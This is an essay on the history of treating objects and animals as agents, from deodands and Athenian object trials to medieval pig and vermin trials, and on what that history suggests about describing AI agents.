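# The history of attributing agency to objects, and what it suggests about attributing minds to machines

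## What it means to treat a thing as an agent

Attributing agency to an object means speaking of it or dealing with it as something that acts, not merely as something involved in what happened. People have done this for about 2,500 years. Athenian courts tried beams that had fallen on people, courts elsewhere in Europe later tried pigs, and until 1846 English juries made owners give up animals and objects that had killed someone. In 2026 people are disputing the habit again, this time over AI agents, which are AI models given tools so they can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Some people say that such a system can "go rogue". Others object that this language shields the company that built it. Their objection rests on a historical claim that treating things as agents has let responsible people escape blame and has fed prejudice against whole groups.

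### One cart, four treatments

*Carts, Ships, and Trains* (Butler, 2020) retells a story from medieval England in which an oxcart belonging to Robert and Leticia Russell crushed their son Geoffrey to death. The parents did not report the death, because they feared that a coroner's jury would declare the cart and oxen a deodand. In English law, a deodand was an animal or object that had caused a death and that its owner therefore had to forfeit, in practice usually by paying its value. They hid the body in bed and prayed to Saint Thomas de Cantilupe. At dusk the boy came back to life, and the family kept its cart. The story comes from the papers on Thomas's canonisation, so it is a miracle tale and not a court record, but its teller expected the audience to understand why parents whose child had just died would worry about losing their oxen.

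People can treat a cart like this one in four ways. They may call it the cause of the death. They may make it liable, charging the death against its value whether or not anyone did wrong. They may blame it, judging that it did wrong and deserves a hostile response. Or they may credit it with a mind, supposing that it wanted the boy dead or at least knew he was there. These are easy to confuse in English. Butler writes that jurors in 1386 "placed the blame" for a boy's fatal fall on some rocks, though all the jurors clearly did was name the rocks and price them at fourpence.

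A thing can be the cause of a death without anyone having to forfeit it. In 1378 a shipman, Thomas Ballard, stood on a manure heap on Billingsgate wharf to untie a boat. The heap caved in and he drowned in the Thames. The jurors found that the boat had not moved and that the bottom of the heap had caused the death, but that it had no value worth taking. A case from Great Yarmouth is a clearer example. Some men in a small boat ran onto a ship's anchor cable at night and drowned, and officials seized the ship with everything in it. In 1383 Parliament held that the ship was not a deodand, a ruling that did not require anyone to deny the cable's part in the drowning.

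Most of these inquests seem to assign liability without blame. London Walks' *Today (February 13) in London History* reprints the coroner's entry for Agnes de Cicestre, who died in Bishopsgate in 1337 when the wheels of a passing cart collapsed and the cart fell on her. The carter ran away in fear, "although he was not suspected of malicious intent". The jurors valued the cart at 6 shillings and 8 pence, a dun horse at 10 shillings, a grey horse blind in both eyes at 4 shillings, a black horse at 6 shillings, and some old sacks and candles at 16½ pence. A sheriff had to answer for the total. It is hard to believe that anyone blamed the sacks and candles for her death.

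People can blame an object without believing that it has a mind. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered the two-year-old James Bulger near Liverpool, and the trial judge remarked that violent videos might be part of the explanation. The press settled on one film, *Child's Play 3*. *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (Cohen, 1972) recounts, in an introduction added in 2002, that *The Sun* staged a public burning of horror videos and Scotland's largest video chain burnt its copies of the film. People who burn a cassette are treating it as an enemy, but they need not think that it meant any harm. Those who burnt the film were also wrong about the cause. Four months later a senior police officer revealed that checks on the boys' homes and on rental lists had found neither that film nor anything like it.

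So the four treatments are not successive steps from causation up to mind. People can blame a thing that caused nothing, or credit a thing with a mind and have no complaint against it. In *Noosemia*, De Santis and Rizzi (2025) coin a word for the feeling, after talking to a generative AI system, that it has intentions and an inner life. They define this as something the user attributes to the system, not a fact about it. They rely on anecdotes and their own experience, without measurements, but the common feeling in their examples is astonishment, and nobody accuses the machine of anything.

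### What practice reveals about belief

A court could hang a pig without supposing that the pig understood the charge. Likewise, we cannot infer from the forfeiture of a cart that people believed the cart was guilty, because they had many other reasons to follow the procedure.

Some verdicts also reflected pity rather than a theory about wheels. An object was usually forfeited only if it was moving when it killed someone, and when a cart ran over a child, some jurors declared that only the wheels had been moving, so the owner lost the wheels and kept the rest. At other times jurors seem to have wanted to penalize someone. In 1336 a drunken seaman slipped from a rope while climbing down a mast, and the jurors valued the rope at ten shillings, more than the price of a decent cow. Butler wonders whether they meant to punish the shipmaster for failing to supervise his men.

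Officials of the bishop of Ely also declared money deodand. In 1313 the bishop had to answer for £50 that they had found sewn into the shirt of Simon Basil, who had drowned while carrying it home to Normandy for his master. Butler treats the declaration as a plain pretext because she doubts the money was heavy enough to stop him swimming. A reader replied under her post that England had no gold coinage in circulation at the time, and that £50 in silver weighed about fifty pounds, more than enough to drown a man. If the reader is right, the officials were correct about the cause of death, though also greedy. The surviving documents are consistent with both explanations.

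The participants' own words, outside the set formulas of a verdict, would be better evidence of belief. So would excuses made on the thing's behalf, or a punishment that took people trouble and brought in nothing. The Russells' conduct is good evidence of what they thought about the king's officers, but no evidence of what they thought about the cart.

### Agency as something people assign

If belief is so hard to recover, a historian may do better to ask when people treated a thing as an agent and what followed. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, recommend asking much the same question about AI. They argue that agency is a status people assign to one another and to things in particular settings, rather than a property a system has more or less of. In their account, this status is tied to who must answer for what. Anthropologists can observe how people assign agency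 unusually directly in languages such as Samoan, where grammatical markers can give clues to whom or what a speaker takes to be the agent.

Timaite and Castelle borrow a scheme from the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman to show what AI researchers leave out. The scheme divides agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the ability to control one's behaviour, design it for a purpose and foresee how others will react. Accountability means that other people praise or blame the behaviour, grant the agent rights and hold it to duties. Timaite and Castelle check six definitions of an agent from 1990s AI research against this scheme. All six include control and design, but only one, by the multi-agent researcher Cristiano Castelfranchi, includes any part of accountability. A medieval cart was the opposite case, since it had no flexibility but there was a legal procedure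 for making somebody answer for it.

This approach is right for studying the past, since records show the agency people assigned to things far better than they show what people believed. But Timaite and Castelle take it too far when they call the idea that AI systems have "increasing" agency nonsensical. If agency means the capacity to act, then how long a system can work at a task without supervision is a measurable fact about the system, whatever people call it. Timaite and Castelle also suggest that companies have an incentive to present their models as agents, because blame may then pass from the developer to an opaque neural network. This is an argument about motive, and whether blame actually shifts this way is a separate, empirical question.

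### Moral panic

Writers often use the term "moral panic" when hostility to a thing spreads through a whole society. The sociologist Cohen gave the term its standard definition in his study of the Mods and Rockers, two British youth subcultures whose seaside disturbances alarmed the country in the 1960s. In a moral panic, some condition, episode or group comes to be "defined as a threat to societal values and interests". The mass media present it in stereotypes, editors, bishops and politicians oppose it, and experts offer diagnoses. The alarm then fades, though it sometimes leads to new laws. Cohen calls the people whom the public casts as villains "folk devils".

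Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, lists the five features that Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda set out in their textbook of 1994:

- concern: some reported conduct or event makes people anxious;
- hostility: they turn on those they hold responsible;
- consensus: the negative reaction is broad and unified;
- disproportion: people exaggerate the extent of the conduct or the threat it poses;
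- volatility: the alarm comes suddenly and can go as quickly.

Garland thinks the list omits two things that mattered to Cohen, the moral soul-searching and the conviction that the trouble is a symptom of something larger ("it's not just this"). The video burnings of 1993 fit all of this rather well, but the deodand does not, because it was routine, lasted for centuries and usually alarmed nobody. Much of the history of treating things as agents therefore lies outside the concept.

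The weakest part of the concept of moral panic is disproportion. Calling a reaction disproportionate requires a measure of the harm that does not depend on the reaction, and critics deny that sociologists have one. In the classic dispute, Stuart Hall and his colleagues argued in 1978 that British alarm about mugging was a moral panic. Waddington (1995) replies in *Mugging as a Moral Panic* that they misread the crime figures, which support the opposite conclusion, and that nobody can tell a panic from a sober appraisal without a criterion of proportion.

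Goode (2008), in *moral panics and disproportionality*, replies that critics of this kind contradict themselves by saying that threat and concern can't be compared, then calling the concern a reasonable response to the threat. The reply is fair but not decisive, because a critic can argue both that the figures fail on Hall's own terms and that those terms were no good to begin with. Goode also offers clues to disproportion, including the use of words like "epidemic" and "plague" and the habit of presenting extreme cases as typical. The vocabulary test is unreliable because people also use "epidemic" to describe real epidemics. His best clue is the atrocity story that turns out to be false. In 1967 the journal *Science* published a report that LSD damaged chromosomes, and the news spread across the United States. A careful refutation in 1971 got far less attention.

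Garland draws a distinction that keeps the concept usable, within limits. Disputes about how many robberies took place, or how large a risk is, have answers that evidence can at least approach. Disputes about how wicked the conduct was do not, and there the word "panic" may express only the analyst's own morals. In Cohen's invented example of a factual dispute, about 200 people a year make fake asylum claims, so a newspaper that describes the country as flooded with them is exaggerating. Evidence can also go against the sceptic. The historian Philip Jenkins, who had spent a decade debunking panics, set out to show that child pornography on the internet was another, and concluded that the problem was real and neglected. It is therefore safe to call a reaction a panic only when somebody has measured the harm independently.

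### The claim and how to test it

The claim about history, and the warning about AI that people draw from it, runs in five steps:

1. People treat a thing as an agent.
2. Blame settles on the thing.
3. The people who made, owned or used it escape, or the public blames a group that it links to the thing.
4. The habit hardens into law, custom or prejudice.
5. Describing AI systems as agents risks the same outcome.

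Each step can fail even when the one before it holds. The easiest to show is that people treated a thing as an agent, which is evident from what they said and did to it. A case doesn't count, though, if they were only using the thing to reach its owner or raise revenue. Showing that they blamed the thing takes more evidence. Insulting, banishing or destroying it is a strong sign of blame when neither money nor safety explains the act. A list of prices like the one for Agnes de Cicestre is evidence against blame.

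The main question is whether the responsible people escaped, and answering it requires asking who would have borne the loss if nobody had treated the thing as an agent. The Russells stood to lose their cart because the law targeted the cart, which is the opposite of an owner escaping. In 1299 a servant fell from his master's horse into the Thames and drowned. The master, Robert Gerodonis, protested that the fault lay with the servant's "imprudence" in taking the horse into deep water, and the king gave him the horse back. The argument that cleared the horse blamed the dead servant and spared the owner a loss. Power may also explain an escape better than anything people say about objects. Cohen observes that a successful panic needs a soft target with little power, and that the British police, whose failures after the murder of the black teenager Stephen Lawrence in 1993 caused a scandal,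 were too strong to serve as folk devils.

With groups, the order of events matters. Goode lists false stories from the American press of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, which said that cocaine made African Americans violent and nearly bulletproof, and that Chinese opium addicts were seducing white women in large numbers. These stories gave the drug a frightening power and slandered the group at the same time. The claim gains support if hostility to a group rose after people began to credit the thing with powers. If people were already hostile and then found an object to attach their hostility to, talk about the object contributed little to it.

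To show that a reaction to a thing became law, one would want evidence that the people who made or kept the rule gave the thing's conduct as their reason. Garland holds that panics do leave lasting systems of control, but he warns against crediting panic when the underlying problem was real, as with child abuse. Profit can also keep a rule in place. In the late fourteenth century, the Commons asked the crown several times to stop taking ships as deodands, and Butler attributes the crown's refusals to the money the privilege brought in.

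Applying this history to AI relies on an analogy, so the argument has all the weaknesses of the historical account. It also has one of its own, because an AI agent, unlike a cart, carries out instructions, so a sentence with the system as its subject may be accurate. But even a true description can still help a company escape a lawsuit, so accuracy wouldn't settle the matter. More direct evidence would come from experiments in which people read about the same harm in different words and then say who should be held responsible, and from actual cases in which a developer tried to avoid liability by blaming the machine.

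## Trials of animals and objects, from Athens to the eighteenth century

Some of the oldest surviving laws about animals that kill people concern oxen. They penalized the owner but prescribed nothing for the ox. In the Mesopotamian city of Eshnunna, early in the second millennium BC, an owner who ignored an official warning that their ox gored people paid 40 shekels of silver if it then killed a man and 15 if it killed a slave. Hammurabi of Babylon, around 1750 BC, set the sums at 30 and 20. Under his laws, the victim's family had no claim if the ox killed someone in the street and there had been no earlier warning.

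The rule in Exodus 21:28–32 is so close to these that it must belong to the same legal tradition, but here the ox always dies. The community stones it, and nobody may eat the meat, so the owner cannot sell it. An owner who had no warning faces no further penalty. An owner who knew that his ox gored and did not pen it in must die as well, unless he pays a ransom. If the victim was a slave, the ox's owner pays the slave's master 30 shekels. Under a rule a few verses later, when one ox kills another, the two owners sell the survivor and split the money. So people stoned the ox because it had killed a human being, not merely because it was dangerous.

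The difference between these laws suggests that blaming an animal did not take pressure off its owner. The Israelite owner could lose his life even though the community stoned his ox, while the Mesopotamian owner, whose ox nobody blamed, paid a fine.

### Axes, stones and a statue

Athenians tried objects and animals at the Prytaneion, the city's ceremonial centre. Gins (2023), in *Casting Justice Before Swine*, lists the kinds of killing tried there: by an unknown person, by an object and by an animal. The orator Demosthenes describes a typical object case, in which a stone or a piece of wood or iron has struck a man dead, and people have the object but do not know who threw it. The object stood in for the missing killer, so convicting it did not let any known person go free.

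The Athenians threw a convicted object out of their territory, but they do not seem to have thought it had a mind. Aeschines, a rival of Demosthenes, reminded a jury in 330 BC that the city banished wood, stones and iron that had fallen on someone, though they had no voice or judgement.

Plato included a version of the procedure in his *Laws* (873e–874a). If an animal kills someone, the relatives prosecute it for murder before rural magistrates, who have it killed and cast over the border. If a lifeless thing kills someone, the nearest neighbour acts as judge, and the thing is also cast over the border. Plato exempts animals that kill in public contests, and lightning, because it comes from a god. He justifies trying the object as purification, since Greeks thought that a killing left a stain on the victim's family until someone dealt with it. This justification does not require believing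 that the object intended to kill.

The most famous Greek story of an object on trial concerns a statue of Theagenes of Thasos, a boxer who won at Olympia in 480 BC. Pausanias, a travel writer of the second century AD, tells it (6.11). After Theagenes died, an enemy flogged his bronze statue every night until it fell on the man and killed him. The man's sons prosecuted the statue for murder, and the Thasians dropped it into the sea. Then their crops failed, and the oracle at Delphi told them to take back their exiles. They recalled the human exiles, but this did not help, and the priestess reminded them of Theagenes. Fishermen caught the statue in their nets, and the Thasians put it back and sacrificed to Theagenes as a god. This is a legend about how a cult began, and Pausanias was writing some six centuries after the boxer's victories. It is weak evidence that the trial took place, but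 better evidence that Greeks found such a trial easy to imagine, and that the same people could treat a statue as a murderer and later as a god.

The Bouphonia, an annual Athenian festival, fits the claim about escaping blame better than any of these cases. Athenians killed an ox for Zeus and then held a trial for its murder. The philosopher Porphyry writes that the women who had carried the water blamed the men who had sharpened the blades. Those men blamed the man who had handed over the axe, he blamed the one who had cut the ox's throat, and that man blamed the knife. Because the knife could not speak, they convicted it and threw it into the sea, although everyone present had seen who killed the ox. Athenians clearly understood how an object could take the blame for people, but these people had only killed an ox, and nobody was demanding a stricter verdict.

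Athenians also joked about blaming objects. Plutarch reports that after a javelin accidentally killed an athlete, the statesman Pericles spent a whole day discussing with the philosopher Protagoras whether the javelin, the thrower or the organisers of the games were responsible. Pericles's son told the story to make fun of his father.

### The sow of Savigny

According to Dinzelbacher's *Animal Trials* (2002), the medieval trials do not descend from the Greek ones. Exodus supplied at most a justification for them. It prescribes stoning for an ox that kills a person, but Gins notes that medieval courts hanged, burned or suffocated animals and never stoned them.

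Europeans used two procedures against animals. Secular courts tried individual domestic animals, most often pigs, for killing or injuring a person. The earliest case Dinzelbacher knows of is a pig burned at Fontenay, near Paris, in 1266 or 1268. Church courts brought cases against swarms of insects or rodents that were destroying crops. His earliest example comes from 1338 or 1339, when the parish priest of Kaltern in the Tyrol pronounced a ban on a swarm of grasshoppers after a jury trial. A few cases fit neither description. In 1474, the authorities in Basel burned a cock for laying an egg, because people thought such eggs hatched basilisks.

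The fullest record of a secular case comes from Savigny-sur-Étang in Burgundy, and Gins goes through it line by line. Shortly before Christmas 1456, people caught a sow and her six piglets, all bloody, with the body of a five-year-old boy, Jehan Martin. The officers of the lady of Savigny, Katherine de Barnault, imprisoned the pigs. Her judge, Nicolas Quarroillon, heard the case on 10 January 1457, with a prosecutor acting for her. Nine named witnesses, a counsellor of the duke of Burgundy, and a notary attended.

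The pigs had no lawyer, and the notary named only their owner, Jehan Bailly, as a defendant. He wrote that the pigs had "committed and perpetrated" murder and homicide through Bailly's fault. The judge asked Bailly three times whether there was any reason why the law should not take its course with the sow, and Bailly replied that he had nothing to say. The judge consulted men who knew the law, considered the custom of Burgundy, and sentenced the sow to hang by her hind feet. The lady had no gallows standing, so the court used a tree. An executioner came about 60 kilometres from Chalon-sur-Saône to carry out the sentence.

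The piglets were harder to judge because nobody could show that they had eaten any of the boy. The judge offered to give them back to Bailly if he would guarantee to return them should proof turn up. Bailly disowned them, and at a later hearing the court awarded them to the lady as ownerless property. Gins suspects that they were roasted and eaten.

The notary recorded that the death was Bailly's fault, but Bailly was neither fined nor imprisoned. He seems to have escaped punishment, though he did lose seven pigs. Gins thinks he kept quiet because speaking up for them would have exposed him to punishment for negligence. The court could have pursued him, and the record does not show whether it spared him because it had the sow to punish.

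### The weevils of Saint-Julien

*Vermin Trials* (Leeson, 2013) describes the usual course of a case against a swarm that was eating crops. The villagers complained to the bishop or to local officials, and a procurator, roughly a district attorney, put their complaint to the bishop's court. The judge might begin by ordering prayers, processions and repentance. If the pests remained, he could appoint lawyers for them and send an officer to read out a summons where they gathered. After three summonses he could convict them by default. The court then nailed its judgment to trees, or had a few specimens brought in to hear it and carried back to tell the others. The pests had some days to leave, on pain of excommunication and anathema, the Church's most solemn curse.

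In 1587 the wine-growers of Saint-Julien, in Savoy, sued the weevils in their vineyards. The court appointed a procurator and an advocate to defend the insects. Lawyers in such cases commonly argued that vermin were also God's creatures and had as much right as the plaintiffs to eat what grew on the earth. The growers eventually tired of the delays and offered the weevils a piece of land called La Grand Feisse as a settlement. The weevils' lawyer rejected the offer, arguing that the insects could not find enough to live on there, and the court sent experts to survey the land. The case lasted eight months, but its outcome is unknown because vermin of some sort destroyed the last page of the record.

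Other courts also made allowances for animals. One at Mainz in the fourteenth century excused some flies for not appearing because they were small and still minors. Another gave pregnant animals an extra fourteen days to leave, with safe conduct. The lawyer Bartholomé Chassenée supposedly made his name defending the rats of Autun, which villagers accused of eating their barley. He argued first that the summons had not reached all the rats, then that the old and feeble ones needed more time, and finally that cats made the journey unsafe for all of them.

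These excuses are weaker evidence than they seem that people credited vermin with minds, because a lawyer whose job is to find procedural objections will find them for any client. Dinzelbacher disagrees, and says it "cannot be doubted" that people expected animals to understand. In his examples, officials summoned vermin at Lausanne in 1452 to answer the charges, and invited beetle larvae at Bern in 1478 to tell their story. But officials used the same words for human defendants, as one would expect if they were following a standard formula.

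### What is on record and what is legend

Most writing in English on these trials goes back to one book, E. P. Evans's *The Criminal Prosecution and Capital Punishment of Animals* (1906). Evans and a handful of earlier scholars collected more than 200 cases, and historians are still finding others. Gins counts at least 52 legal actions against pigs between the thirteenth and nineteenth centuries. Pigs account for more than a quarter of all known cases and more than half of those from premodern France. Dinzelbacher places most trials in France, with others in Switzerland, the Tyrol, Germany, the Netherlands and the southern Slavic lands. He finds very few in Italy and Spain, and none in England or Scandinavia before the eighteenth century. He also asks whether Italy and Spain really had so few trials or whether nobody has looked for them. The practice peaked between about 1500 and 1700, so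 it was not a relic of the Dark Ages.

The best proof that the hangings took place is that officials claimed expenses for them. In 1349 the prison at Pont-de-l'Arche in Normandy charged two deniers a day to keep a pig for 146 days, the same rate as for a human prisoner. In 1404 carpenters at Rouvre in Burgundy received more than seven francs for building gallows for three pigs that had killed a child. The clerks entered these sums among their other expenses without comment.

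The receipts rarely mention a trial, and the famous stories go beyond what they record. In the best known, the authorities dressed a sow in human clothes and hanged her at Falaise, in Normandy, in 1386. Dubois (2017), in *L'exécution de la truie de Falaise en 1387*, examines the only genuine document, a receipt dated 9 January 1387 by the modern calendar. The hangman acknowledges in it ten sous for dragging and hanging a sow of about three years old, and ten deniers for a new pair of gloves. The sow belonged to Jouvet Le Maçon and had eaten the face of his three-month-old child, who died. The receipt doesn't mention a trial or human clothes.

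Dubois traces the rest to later writers. In 1814 a local priest, Pierre-Gilles Langevin, turned the father and the owner into two different men. In 1826 he added the jacket, the breeches, the white gloves and a human mask. He also described a painting of the scene in his church, which workmen had whitewashed around 1820. He had not mentioned the painting in 1814, when readers could still have checked it. A nine-day trial, a defence lawyer and a crowd of pigs brought to watch come from a collection of "curious facts" that archivists can no longer find. An illustrator drew the clothed sow in 1872, and Evans used a picture of the scene as his frontispiece.

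These errors have spread widely. In *Bugs and Beasts Before the Law*, Humphrey (2011) repeats the story of the clothed pig. He also writes that the court granted the Saint-Julien weevils their own vineyard, but the surviving pages contain only a rejected offer of land. The historian Michel Pastoureau wrote that the sow of Savigny confessed under torture, but Gins finds no evidence of this in the record. The story of Chassenée's rats comes from later writers, not a court register, so it is safest to treat it as an anecdote about a clever lawyer.

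Evans also used a loose standard for counting cases. Arseneault and Collard (2023), in *Crimes against Reproduction*, repeat his earliest one, a proceeding against moles in the Aosta valley in 824, about five centuries before the first church trial that Dinzelbacher accepts. Evans's list is good enough to show that the practice existed and roughly where, but it is a poor guide to what people said or wore at any given hanging. How the cases got onto the list is also a concern for anyone using it for statistics.

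### The objection that beasts cannot be guilty

Educated people objected to these trials from the start. In 1283, less than twenty years after the case of the Fontenay pig, a royal official named Philippe de Beaumanoir wrote down the customs of the Beauvais region. He argued that animals cannot be responsible for what they do because they do not know good from evil and cannot intend harm, and he thought lords held the trials for the money. Thomas Aquinas had made the theological case earlier that century. He held that an animal has the nature God gave it and is capable of neither guilt nor punishment, so cursing it for its own sake is pointless, and cursing it as God's creature is blasphemy.

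The argument that animals cannot be guilty persisted, and nobody refuted it. In 1666 a member of a Protestant council in Bern said that the ox had never received a law, so it could not sin by breaking one, and therefore nobody could punish it. Defence lawyers made the same point in the vermin trials, though Leeson remarks that it had little chance in a court that had already appointed counsel for grasshoppers.

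The trials continued for centuries after Beaumanoir explained why they made no sense as judgments of guilt. Either the judges rejected his argument, or they were not trying to establish guilt in his sense. Burgundian custom suggests the latter. A collection of customary law compiled between about 1270 and 1360 provides that an ox or horse that kills someone shall not die, and that the lord shall seize it and sell it for his own profit. Other animals that kill are to be hanged by the hind feet. No theory of animal responsibility would excuse oxen and condemn pigs, but the higher value of oxen and horses explains the distinction.

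Dinzelbacher writes that he knows of no law that even mentions summoning an animal before a judge. The custumal prescribes a punishment without describing a trial, so it does not quite contradict him, but it does show that animal punishments had more of a written basis than he allows. Gins adds that courts did not always follow the custumal, as when a horse was executed in Dijon in 1389.

Some cases cannot have been about money. The criminal register of the Paris priory of Saint-Martin-des-Champs records that a horse killed a man at Bondy in 1317, and that its owner hid it before the judges could take it. The judges made him pay a fine and the value of the horse, then had a figure of the horse dragged and hanged anyway. They already had the money, and the figure posed no danger to anyone. In 1494 a judge near Clermont condemned a pig "in detestation and horror of the said crime", and wanted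 to make an example of it. This counts as blame by the test relevant to this history, even if the judge had no view about the pig's mind.

### Order, crisis and human superiority

Nineteenth-century scholars thought that people who put animals and objects on trial were childish or savage. The dates of the trials alone make that hard to believe. Three better explanations have replaced that view, along with an economic one that needs its own section.

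The historian Esther Cohen saw the trials as rituals that restored a just order after an animal had upset it by killing a person. Humphrey gives a psychological version of this view, in which people feared that the world might have no laws, and a court could "domesticate chaos" by calling a senseless death a crime. He argues that revenge cannot be the whole motive, because people also tried statues, and that protection cannot be either, because a pope once put his predecessor's corpse on trial.

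This may be right about the statue of Theagenes, but it is much less convincing about pigs. Pigs wandered freely, parents left babies in cradles, and everyone knew the danger. Dubois finds that the same Falaise hangman had already executed four young pigs between November 1383 and August 1384, for the deaths of three infants. People may have been horrified by these deaths, but they can hardly have found them inexplicable. Gins objects more broadly that such theories assume medieval people lived in constant dread, and that this assumption comes from modern scholars, not from the sources.

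Dinzelbacher explains the trials mainly as a response to crisis. In his account, extreme measures seemed necessary to keep order in the later Middle Ages, and authorities were learning to open criminal proceedings without waiting for a victim's family to complain. An animal trial let them appear active and in control when a community faced a threat it could not otherwise handle. His point about procedure is persuasive because it explains why the trials appear in the thirteenth century and why so many officials took part. Crisis explains less, because the first cases came before the famines and plague of the fourteenth century and the trials peaked well after them.

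He also thinks that the trials brought animals into the same community of justice as humans. In 1379, for instance, Duke Philip the Bold of Burgundy pardoned most of two herds of imprisoned pigs and let only the four guiltiest die. Gins argues the reverse, that the trials displayed human superiority. People made the laws, ran the court and decided what the killing meant, which confirmed that they were the animals with reason. In the Savigny record, the boy is a named person and the pigs are Bailly's unnamed property. On this reading, the notary could write that a sow had committed murder without giving her the status of a human.

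Gins's account fits the documents better here, at least for Savigny. A pig that mattered to the court as a defendant would presumably have been listed as one. But it is difficult to think of a pig trial that would count against the theory, since a court that treats a pig like a human criminal is said to be displaying human law, and one that treats it as livestock is said to be displaying human rank. Gins does not claim to explain every case, though, and warns that looking for a single cause of all animal trials is like looking for a general theory of holes.

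The same custumal prescribes hanging by the hind feet for "other beasts or Jews" who killed. Some scholars think the upside-down hanging made pigs human, but Gins thinks it made Jews into beasts, in a setting where Christians already compared Jews with pigs and dogs and denied that they used reason properly. The passage shows that people who despised Jews could use an animal punishment to degrade them, but not that punishing animals caused the contempt, which was older. That contempt also works by denying a group full human standing, whereas the claim being tested is about giving things too much standing.

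### Leeson's tithe model

The economist Leeson explains only the church trials, not the trials of pigs. The Church relied largely on tithes for its income, a tax of about 10 per cent on crops and livestock. Farmers evaded it by hiding sheaves, opening new fields without declaring them, and mixing lightly taxed crops in with heavily taxed ones. Collectors could not catch them, so the Church relied on spiritual penalties, from sin up to anathema, which God would enforce without inspectors. These penalties worked only on people who believed in them. Leeson suggests that vermin trials let churchmen advertise anathema by pronouncing it on pests such as beetles.

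The model has one farmer, Pierre, with a harvest worth y. He owes a tithe at rate t, and he declares an amount x, which can be as low as some minimum that the collector will accept. If the Church's penalties are real, each unit that he hides costs him φ. He thinks there is a probability μ that they are real. So he chooses x to make this as large as possible:

y − tx − μφ(y − x)

Hiding one more unit saves him t and costs him μφ on average. He declares everything if μ is at least t/φ and the minimum otherwise. When belief is already above t/φ, the court has nothing to gain from a trial, so it does not hold one.

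Suppose Pierre's belief that the Church's power is real, μ, is below the threshold when beetles attack the fields. The court chooses how long the trial will run, which Leeson represents by σ, the chance that the beetles die or move on by themselves before it ends. If the Church's power is real, they are certain to be gone by then. If they go, Pierre raises his belief by Bayes's rule to μ/(μ + σ(1 − μ)). If they stay, he concludes that the power is bogus.

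The court therefore has a trade-off. A quick trial is impressive if the beetles leave, but they probably won't. A slow trial nearly always succeeds and impresses nobody, since every farmer knows that winter kills beetles. The best choice is the longest trial that still brings Pierre's belief up to the line t/φ when it succeeds:

σ = μ(φ − t) / (t(1 − μ))

Suppose the tithe is 0.1, the penalty is 0.25 and Pierre's initial belief is 0.2. He needs a belief of 0.4 to pay in full. The formula gives σ = 0.375, and the beetles leave half the time, whether through God or luck. If the harvest is worth 100 and Pierre can get away with declaring 60, he pays 6 without a trial. With a trial, he pays 10 half the time and 6 the other half, so the Church collects 8 on average. The scheme works even if Pierre knows exactly what the court is doing, because a success is still some evidence. This result comes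 from a theory of persuasion by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow.

The model is elegant, and some of the evidence for it is good. The clergy clearly saw a connection between vermin and tithes. Courts did tell plaintiffs to pay their tithes. At Troyes in 1516, the judge who cursed the insects also reminded the villagers to pay theirs "without fraud", and Chassenée recommended exact payment of tithes as a remedy for infestation.

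They may not have held the trials for that purpose. Leeson's model predicts that courts will draw trials out, and he points to the repeated adjournments and the eight months spent on the Saint-Julien weevils. But lawyers draw out cases in which no tithes are at stake, too. Eight months is also too long to fit the model, because by Leeson's own reasoning a trial that outlasts the insects' season persuades nobody. If he is right, a sensible court would have avoided his best-documented long trial. The model further predicts longer trials where belief was stronger, but he acknowledges that no data exist to test this.

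Leeson also tests his theory against where and when the trials took place. It predicts that courts held vermin trials where heretics had weakened belief, above all the Vaudois, or Waldensians, who denied that corrupt priests had any power to curse. He takes 46 vermin trials from Evans's list, dated between 1450 and 1700, and maps them against known Waldensian areas and against places with at least a dozen witch trials, which he uses as a rough sign of heresy. Both the vermin trials and the heresy cluster in eastern France, northern Italy and western Switzerland. He then divides France, Italy and Switzerland into nine regions and the years 800 to 1800 into centuries, which gives 90 observations, and regresses vermin trials on witch trials. The coefficient is 0.54, significant at the 1 per cent level. It falls to 0.41, significant at the 5 per cent level, when he allows for fixed differences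 between regions and between centuries.

Leeson rightly calls this evidence "far from definitive". Witch trials alone account for only about 14 per cent of the variation. More seriously, a region where courts were busy in a given century, or where the archives survived, will show more trials of every kind. The controls cannot remove this effect, because they account only for what stays constant in a region or affects every region at once. The two kinds of trial also shared ideas and texts. Arseneault and Collard, drawing on other historians' research, note that publishers even issued treatises on witchcraft and on animal trials together. We would therefore expect both kinds of trial in the same places even without a tithe motive.

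The model also has an internal problem, because it assumes that farmers stopped believing when the beetles stayed. Dinzelbacher reports that the beetles usually did stay, and that the clergy then explained that God was punishing the people for their sins. If farmers accepted this, failure did the Church little harm. But a Bayesian should count success as evidence only to the extent that failure would have counted against the belief, so a farmer who has an excuse ready for every failure should learn very little from a success. The model can survive if farmers were worse at reasoning than Pierre, but its main appeal was supposed to be that it treated them as good reasoners.

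Esther Cohen attributed the persistence of the trials to popular pressure, which villagers applied through hired lawyers while many theologians and jurists disapproved. Most likely, farmers asked the church to curse pests because they had no effective pesticide, and the churchmen who gave in also used the occasion to remind them about tithes.

### Who paid

In the secular trials, the owner nearly always lost the animal, whether or not the court thought he was at fault. The dead person's family got nothing. Roman law had let an injured party take the animal that did the harm, but Gins notes that medieval authorities almost always killed it or kept it for themselves. They made money when they sold an ox, but hanging a pig meant paying for the executioner, the rope and the gloves. At Falaise, the king's officer paid these expenses for the hanging of a sow that belonged to Jouvet Le Maçon, the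 father of the dead child.

When a court hanged a pig, people still asked whether a human was at fault. Dubois suggests that officials may have stepped in at Falaise to make sure that Le Maçon had not killed the baby himself, because parents were known to use pigs to get rid of an unwanted child's body. In early fifteenth-century Burgundy, a court imprisoned the parents of a child whom a pig had eaten, and had them stripped and beaten in public. By contrast, when Jacquot Pépin ran over a boy with his cart at Dijon in 1440, the court accepted that he had lost control of his horses. The mayor and his men then tried to seize the horses. Gins thinks that they may have wanted to punish the animals in his place, although horses were also valuable, and English officials were taking horses in similar circumstances for the king's profit.

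Nobody owned the weevils, so the church trials had no human culprit to protect. The villagers paid for the lawyers and surveyors, and at Saint-Julien they also offered land. When the curse failed, the priests told them that their own sins had brought the insects and that they should pay more tithes. This shifted the blame from the insects to the villagers, and the clergy kept their authority. Gins mentions that an apparent cock that laid an egg was as bad an omen in traditional China as in Basel, but in China the public rebuke fell on government officials, who were responsible for keeping the realm in harmony.

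## Bleeding hosts, idols and witches' familiars: when powers in things were held against people, 1200 to 1700

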